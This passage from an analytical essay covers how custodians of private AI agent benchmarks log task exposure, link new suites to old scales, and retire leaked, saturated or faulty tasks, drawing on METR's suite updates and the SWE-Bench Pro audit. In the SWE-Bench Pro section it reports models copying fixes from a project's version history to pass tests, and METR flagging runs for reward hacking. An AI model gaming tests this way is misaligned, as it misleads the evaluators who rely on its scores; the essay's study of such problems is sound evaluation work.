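The easiest precaution is to keep an exposure log, which lets the custodian work out later which models could have learned from which tasks. For each run of the freight billing task, the custodian would record the date, the exact model, whose servers handled the run, what those servers could store, which files the agent opened and whether it passed. The log should also list every author, baseliner and reviewer who has seen the task.

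Rotating subsets expose fewer tasks per test but make scores less precise. At a pass rate of 50%, testing a model on 25 of the 50 tasks raises the standard error of its score from about 7 points to 10. A developer that receives one half in March and the other in September has still seen every task after two tests. Giving each developer a fixed half avoids this, but competing models then face different tasks, and the custodian has to adjust for differences in difficulty.

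A stricter rule counts only a developer's first encounter with each task, which uses up tasks quickly. Between February 3 and May 8, 2026, METR added seven models from only three developers to its time-horizon page. If METR had run an entirely new suite on all seven, only three results would have counted. With 75 new tasks a year, a developer that releases a model every two months would be tested on 12 or 13 new tasks each time, giving a standard error of 14 percentage points. With one test every six months, it would be tested on about 38, and the error would fall to 8 points.

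The rule is therefore practical only if the custodian saves its sealed tasks for models whose results will affect an important decision, such as whether a developer needs stronger safeguards. It can test routine releases on older tasks. METR already prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, but it cites limited capacity, not secrecy, as the reason.

METR has published some rules that limit exposure. Like *GUIGuard-Bench*, METR restricts where its private tasks may run. It also chooses and adjusts the agent software on a small development set before running the larger test set, which avoids repeated trial runs on the test tasks and keeps METR from fitting the software to them.

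In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) plan to share their private problems in obscure programming languages only with evaluators who agree not to redistribute them. They also plan to publish each model's overall accuracy and types of error, but never its result on a particular problem. The agreement covers the evaluators, not the companies whose servers run the models. Neither METR's page nor the *EsoLang-Bench* plan limits how many models may run a task or requires that only first encounters count.

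### What exam boards pay

Educators have dealt with overexposed test questions for much longer than agent evaluators have. Educational measurement researchers Gierl, Armoush and colleagues explain that students can take computer-based tests more often, so instructors need large question banks to keep any one question from becoming too familiar. Test designers can also cap the share of test-takers who see each question. If the cap is r and each exam has k questions, the bank needs at least k/r questions.

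If each question may be shown to at most one test-taker in ten, a 40-question exam needs a bank of 400 questions. Gierl and colleagues estimate that one question for a high-stakes exam costs $1,500 to $2,000, so the bank would cost $600,000 to $800,000. Under the same cap, a 50-task agent suite would need 500 tasks, which would cost $50 million at $100,000 each.

More elaborate questions cost more. The National Academies' *Item Development* gives the costs of creating and reviewing questions for NAEP, a national assessment of American school students:

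| Type of question | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| Selected response, such as multiple choice | $1,000–2,500 |
| Constructed response, written by the student | $1,500–3,500 |
| Scenario-based task | $6,000–20,000 |
| Average for a typical mix | About $3,700 |

The most expensive scenario-based tasks cost about as much as the six-hour freight billing task. The 200-hour rebuild with two baselines costs 70 to 100 times the NAEP average. These figures leave out pilot testing on students, which the National Academies describe as a large part of development costs.

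Exam developers also generate questions with software. Gierl and Lai (2013) describe a method in which specialists write a template and list the content that can fill it, and a program combines the pieces. One template can produce hundreds or thousands of questions. But the initial investment is large, and *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation* notes that it pays off only above a minimum number of questions. If making the billing environment reusable cost an extra $100,000 and saved $16,500 on each later task, the custodian would need seven later tasks to recover the money, which is a lot from one family in a suite of 50.

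The biggest difference from exam boards is that agents improve much faster from year to year than students do. An exam board can therefore reuse a sound question years later. A custodian of agent tasks can adopt the board's exposure controls, but they don't prevent saturation, which is the main reason replacement costs so much.

### Tying a new suite to the old scale

If a custodian replaces most of its tasks, a higher score may mean a better model or just an easier suite. Exam boards handle this by keeping some questions in both versions. A custodian can do the same with agent tasks, using the Rasch model described earlier. Each separate fit has its own arbitrary zero, so the custodian uses the shared tasks to align the two scales.

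Suppose three shared tasks have difficulties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the old scale and 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 on the new one. Their averages are 1.0 and 0.6, so the custodian adds 0.4 to every difficulty and ability estimate on the new scale. A new task's difficulty of 2.0 becomes 2.4 on the old scale.

Three shared tasks are too few in practice. If the difference between the scales has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks, nine shared tasks give an adjustment with a standard error of 0.17. With a slope of 1, that is an error of about 18% in every horizon on the new suite, or nearly a month of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time. With 25 shared tasks, the error falls to about 10%.

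The shared tasks also must not have leaked. If several have leaked, new models will pass them too often, and the adjustment will make those models look more capable than they are. Tasks that every current model passes don't help either, because they provide little information about the models' relative ability. The custodian therefore needs to carry over some of its hardest unleaked tasks, which are also the ones it has most reason to protect.

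Another option is to run old models on the new tasks while those models are still available. By January 2026, METR could no longer run some of its earlier models on the new suite, and others needed different agent software. An open-weight model would make a good permanent reference, since the custodian can keep its own copy.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR's time horizons also link suites through human time, since a task that takes a human two hours should in principle mean the same thing in any suite. The January 2026 update shows that this link is weaker than that principle implies.

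METR added 73 tasks and left 102 of the original 170 unchanged. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the old rate implies that horizons grow about tenfold and the new one about 17-fold. Most of the difference came from re-measuring models that had not changed:

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
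| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one.

METR also changed its test software. To check the effect of this change, it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software. The horizons were nearly identical, for example 116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The two trends also used slightly different sets of models, which may account for part of the shift. METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

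The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's confidence interval, but this is only mildly reassuring because, as METR notes, the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites share most of theirs. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, while none of the different ways ErnestScribbler treated human times changed it by as much as 10%.

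METR calls the shift a natural consequence of updating the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It added existing HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, so the contents of the suite depended partly on which tasks were ready. Some readers took the change as news about AI. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, calls the faster estimate of progress the update's most relevant news for people who follow the field.

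A custodian could reduce this problem by fixing quotas before building any tasks. It might require ten tasks in each of five ranges of human time, set the share of debugging and research tasks, and allow no more than two tasks from any family. It should also avoid choosing tasks because the current best model fails them. Suppose a model always passes 30 of 90 candidates, always fails 30, and passes the rest half the time. After one run of each, the custodian keeps the 45 or so that the model failed. If the same model tries those again, its score will rise from zero to about 17%, even though the model hasn't changed.

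Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Plotting how hard tasks are for AI against how long they take humans, separately for old and new tasks, would show whether the new ones are unusually hard or easy for their length. Kinniment and colleagues' report on TH2 includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

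### Published schedules

*EsoLang-Bench* has an unusually specific refresh plan. Sharma and Chopra set the first refresh for November 1, 2026, six months after the public release, with another every six months. Each time, they plan to add at least 40 new private problems and rerun every reported model on the public and private problems together. They will add the dated results to the leaderboard and keep the older ones, so readers can follow the trend.

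No announcement of the November refresh seems to have appeared by early December, though Sharma and Chopra may still have carried it out. The plan amounts to 80 problems a year, slightly more than the 75 long tasks in the example above. But these are short programming problems with six test cases each and no human baseline. Even so, Sharma and Chopra say that writing reference solutions in all five languages is labour-intensive and is the main limit on the benchmark's size.

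Dong and colleagues report that another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, changes its pool of tasks on a declared schedule, but they do not give the interval or say whether the maintainers have kept to it. They also recommend giving each combination of task, environment and grader a version number. If the custodian changed the freight billing grader in June, readers could tell which results came from the old version.

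METR released suites in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about ten months apart. The January suite lasted 99 days. If a replacement takes six months to build, a custodian whose suite lasts 99 days has to start on the next one almost three months before releasing the current one to avoid a gap.

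## When should a task or a whole suite be retired?

A custodian retires a task or suite by no longer counting it in reported results. The custodian can keep the files, and some earlier scores may still be valid.

| Trigger | Response | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed leak | Drop the task for every model that may have trained on it | Still valid for models trained before the leak |
| Suspected leak | Report scores with and without the task | Report both ways |
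| Saturation | Restrict the suite to weaker models; close it for the leading ones | Still valid |
| Defect | Repair the task and rerun it, or drop it for every model | Rescore or withdraw |
| Drift | Restore the old surroundings, or issue a new version with a new human time | Valid up to the change |

If the freight billing repair task turned up in one developer's training data, the custodian would drop it only for that developer's later models. If it turned up on a public forum, the custodian would drop it for any model trained after that date. A defect in the grader affects old results too, because the grader was wrong from the start.

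Evaluators who report a score with and without the possibly leaked tasks sometimes don't need to settle whether a leak happened. Leaving out METR's public tasks barely changed most models' time horizons, so the question mattered only for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell substantially.

### When is a suite saturated enough to close?

Akhtar and colleagues propose an index of saturation that compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

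S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An S near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. For a suite of 200 tasks where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 90%, S is 0.77, which counts as high saturation.

That result depends on an arbitrary choice by Akhtar and colleagues to calculate SE as if a benchmark had only √n tasks, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their study. With the real number of tasks, S falls to 0.03, which counts as low. Using the real number for all 60 of their benchmarks left the ranking much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one.

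The index can also be high for a suite that is still too hard. If the top five models all scored between 25% and 30% on the 200 tasks, S would be 0.91. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation. A custodian who retired the suite at that point would lose tasks that are still useful for ruling out a capability.

A custodian could instead base its rule on the conclusion it needs to draw. For example, it could stop using a suite to bound the leading models once the upper end of a model's confidence interval exceeds three times the estimate. On METR's 2025 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been the first of the recent leading models to trigger this rule, with an upper bound 4.4 times its estimate. On the January 2026 suite, Opus 4.6 would have triggered it on February 20, eleven weeks before METR warned about readings above 16 hours. The factor of three reflects hindsight,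 but a custodian could choose a similar threshold before seeing any results.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one score and, instead of retiring any, automatically gives less weight to those that no longer separate the top models. According to the paper, this should also suppress contaminated benchmarks, but that works only if the contamination helps all the top models. If one developer had trained on the freight billing suite, its models would outscore the others, and the method would give the suite more weight.

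### The cost of retiring too late or too early

A custodian that keeps a compromised task reports scores that are too high, while one that drops a sound task wastes the money it spent on it. Let π be the probability that the task is compromised, H the harm a misleading result would do, and K the value of the task if it is sound. Keeping the task costs πH on average and dropping it costs (1 − π)K, so the custodian should drop it when

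π > K / (K + H)

If a misleading result would do $1 million of harm, the custodian should drop the freight billing task, worth about $17,000, once the probability of a leak passes 2%. For the 200-hour rebuild, worth $259,000, the threshold is 21%. But if the rebuild has only an eighth of its useful life left, it is worth about $32,000 and the threshold falls to 3%. The harm, H, is very hard to estimate, so the formula mainly supports giving up cheap or ageing tasks readily and investigating a suspected leak before giving up expensive new ones.

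Retiring a suite late also makes its results depend more on how they are analysed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. METR cites this as an example of its results becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturates.

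Retiring a suite early breaks the trend, because the custodian has to link a new suite to the old scale sooner. It can also leave faults undiscovered. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, 45 public tasks in which agents use the code from scientific papers to reproduce their results. After the best agents reached the ceiling, the researchers found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. Closing the benchmark as soon as it saturated would have left the faults in the historical record.

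Nadgir and colleagues object to the habit of replacing every saturated benchmark with a harder one. The top agent still passes all 39 tasks in their repaired version, but the benchmark can measure other things. GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of the tasks with one agent program and 51.3% with another. Models also underestimated their own success, reporting an average confidence of 32% when they passed 93% of the time. These are good reasons to keep running a public benchmark but weaker reasons to keep running a private one, because every additional run on a hosted model exposes the tasks again, and none of these measurements helps to rule out a capability.

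### Dropping tasks without biasing the score

A custodian can also bias a score by choosing which tasks to drop. Suppose 30 tasks in a 200-task suite leaked, but the leak did not help a model that passes half the suite. The model passes 15 of the leaked tasks and 85 of the other 170, so it scores 50% with or without the leaked tasks. Dropping only the 15 leaked tasks it passed would lower its score to 46% (85 of 185), while dropping only the 15 it failed would raise it to 54% (100 of 185). The custodian therefore has to drop all 30, and preferably decide on the list before seeing the results.

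An audit that looks at only one kind of result can introduce the same bias. OpenAI reviewed only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it will miss many tests that accept bad work. Nadgir and colleagues checked both kinds of result, looking for correct work among the failures and skipped steps among the passes. They also searched all the runs for answers that were already in the files.

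### The 2025 deprecation framework

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest proposal for retiring benchmarks. They list seven criteria but set no numerical thresholds, because they want precedents to build up over time, as in case law. Three of the criteria, saturation, contamination and a high rate of annotation errors, largely match the triggers above. Another, semantic drift, occurs when a word or label has changed meaning since the benchmark was created.

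The remaining criteria concern the design of the benchmark. A benchmark is statistically biased if, for example, it tests anomaly detection with so few anomalies that a model can score well by never reporting one. A task is obsolete if nobody needs the skill any more, and San Joaquin and colleagues suggest unscrambling letters may be an example. An assumption is invalidated if the test no longer resembles the real work, such as when a benchmark asks for one fact hidden in a long document but users need to combine several.

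Deprecating a benchmark takes three steps. The first is to assess it and choose between full deprecation and partial deprecation, which keeps the sound parts. Leaked items or a few wrong labels may need only partial deprecation, while an obsolete task usually needs full deprecation. The second step is to write a report that gives the reasons, the affected version, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on interpreting old results. The third is to notify users, preferably through the same channels as the original announcement.

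Normally a benchmark's developers would decide when to retire it. But developers may want to protect their earlier work, and some benchmarks have no maintainer left, so San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish their own lists of deprecated benchmarks. In one of their scenarios, a safety institute urgently deprecates a test of dangerous chemistry skills and tells its developers afterwards. The developers appeal and repair the test, and the institute directs users to the new version. An appeal needs at least a contact person and a deadline, and San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts.

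San Joaquin and colleagues take no position on whether benchmarks should have private test sets, but several parts of their framework work only if outsiders can see the tasks. The assessment relies on published criticism and user feedback. An outside body needs evidence of faults before it can list a benchmark, and a developer's appeal means little if nobody else can check the repair. A detailed report from the custodian could also spoil a private task by revealing a bug, such as the freight billing grader mishandling shipments that cross midnight.

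Some parts of retirement would be easier with a private suite, because the custodian controls every run and can stop people from using a retired task without persuading anyone. Developers could still quote old scores.

The notice period would be a problem, however. One of the framework's partly fictional sample reports announces in May 2025 that the original SWE-bench will be deprecated in November. That six-month notice period is nearly twice as long as METR's January 2026 suite lasted. The sample report also recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI itself abandoned in February 2026.

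### The SWE-Bench Pro case

OpenAI next recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 1,865 coding tasks from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three parts. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects. A private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by startups, and Scale publishes the scores but not the code. Scale holds back another 858 tasks, from other open-source projects, for its own analysis.

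Scale designed the benchmark to resist contamination. It chose open-source projects whose licences might discourage developers from training on them, and it bought access to code that was never public. People also checked the tasks at three stages, including a review of the tests.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report results on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro instead of on SWE-bench Verified. Its contamination check had found far fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI acknowledged that SWE-Bench Pro was "not perfect", but its evidence for the switch concerned contamination, not the quality of the tests.

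Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. More generous test conditions probably explain some of this rise. GPT-5 originally scored 23.3%, but Scale Labs also lists it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Scale limited some models to 50 turns and a fixed cost, and gave others 250 turns and no cost limit.

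OpenAI then audited the public set. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to each project ran the tests and investigated the failures several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

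The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% were broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this last group, and the agents put 4.1% there.

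OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8 (date from Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026), four and a half months after making it. OpenAI named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

The endorsement ended more because of defects than leaks, but leaks did contribute to the benchmark's problems. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed every sound task would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Even if it passed every task with a lenient test, 4 or 5 points remain unexplained on either review's figures. It could have earned those points through lucky guesses or by following the project's conventions, but it could also have known the original fix.

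Models could sometimes find that fix during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from a project's version history. After the company switched to another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on its coding index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Late retirement therefore affected the ranking of the leading agents as well as their scores.

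The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had found the same shortcut and repaired it instead of dropping the benchmark. CAIS's version, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, hides the project's history until grading and blocks access to GitHub, where the fixes are online. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. The repair also did not fix the faulty instructions and tests, so a custodian that fixes one problem still has to look for others.

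### Who audits a private suite?

OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because Scale had published 731 tasks with their tests and solutions. Outsiders cannot check the 276 private tasks or the 858 held-out ones, which Scale built with the same method. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale takes this as evidence that unseen code is a better test of general ability. GPT-5's drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the private tasks might be harder or have more faulty tests.

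Even carefully maintained suites probably have some of the same faults. Hu cites an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. A custodian could repeat OpenAI's procedure on its own tasks, but with five engineers per task, five more people would know each solution, and using hosted AI agents would send the graders to a developer.

A small random sample would reveal much less. If 30% of the suite were broken, an outside auditor who reviewed 30 tasks under a confidentiality agreement would find about nine broken ones, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a bad suite from a good one. But if only 5% were broken, the auditor would have a 21% chance of finding none.

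### What private custodians have disclosed

METR has published the clearest record of removals from a mostly private suite. It dropped 15 tasks in January 2026, which amounts to losing 9% of its original suite in about ten months. The reasons it gives all concern faults in the tasks, and it does not mention leaks. METR may have found no leaks, or it may not have looked for them systematically.

The announcement does not name the 15 tasks or give the number removed for each reason. It does show that the number of tasks of at least 8 hours more than doubled, while the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. METR published data for both suites, so outsiders may be able to work out which tasks were removed, but not why.

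Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on a web forum that updates to HCAST are generally newer tasks, clarifications and bug fixes. METR says it sometimes has to repair tasks during an evaluation. Software and staff flag runs for possible reward hacking, and several reviewers check those runs before METR finalises any changes to the scores. METR keeps its 2025 estimates online next to the newer ones.

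METR does not seem to have published a rule for when it will retire a task or suite. It restricted the January suite, without closing it, by warning about readings above 16 hours, but it announced no threshold in advance. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, but it also seems to have no public retirement policy.

A custodian could disclose most of what San Joaquin and colleagues ask for without describing any task. If it retired the freight billing task, it could announce that version 1.3 of the suite drops one private four-to-eight-hour debugging task because of a grading error. It could then list every affected model's score before and after the change, and name a contact for developers who want to appeal.
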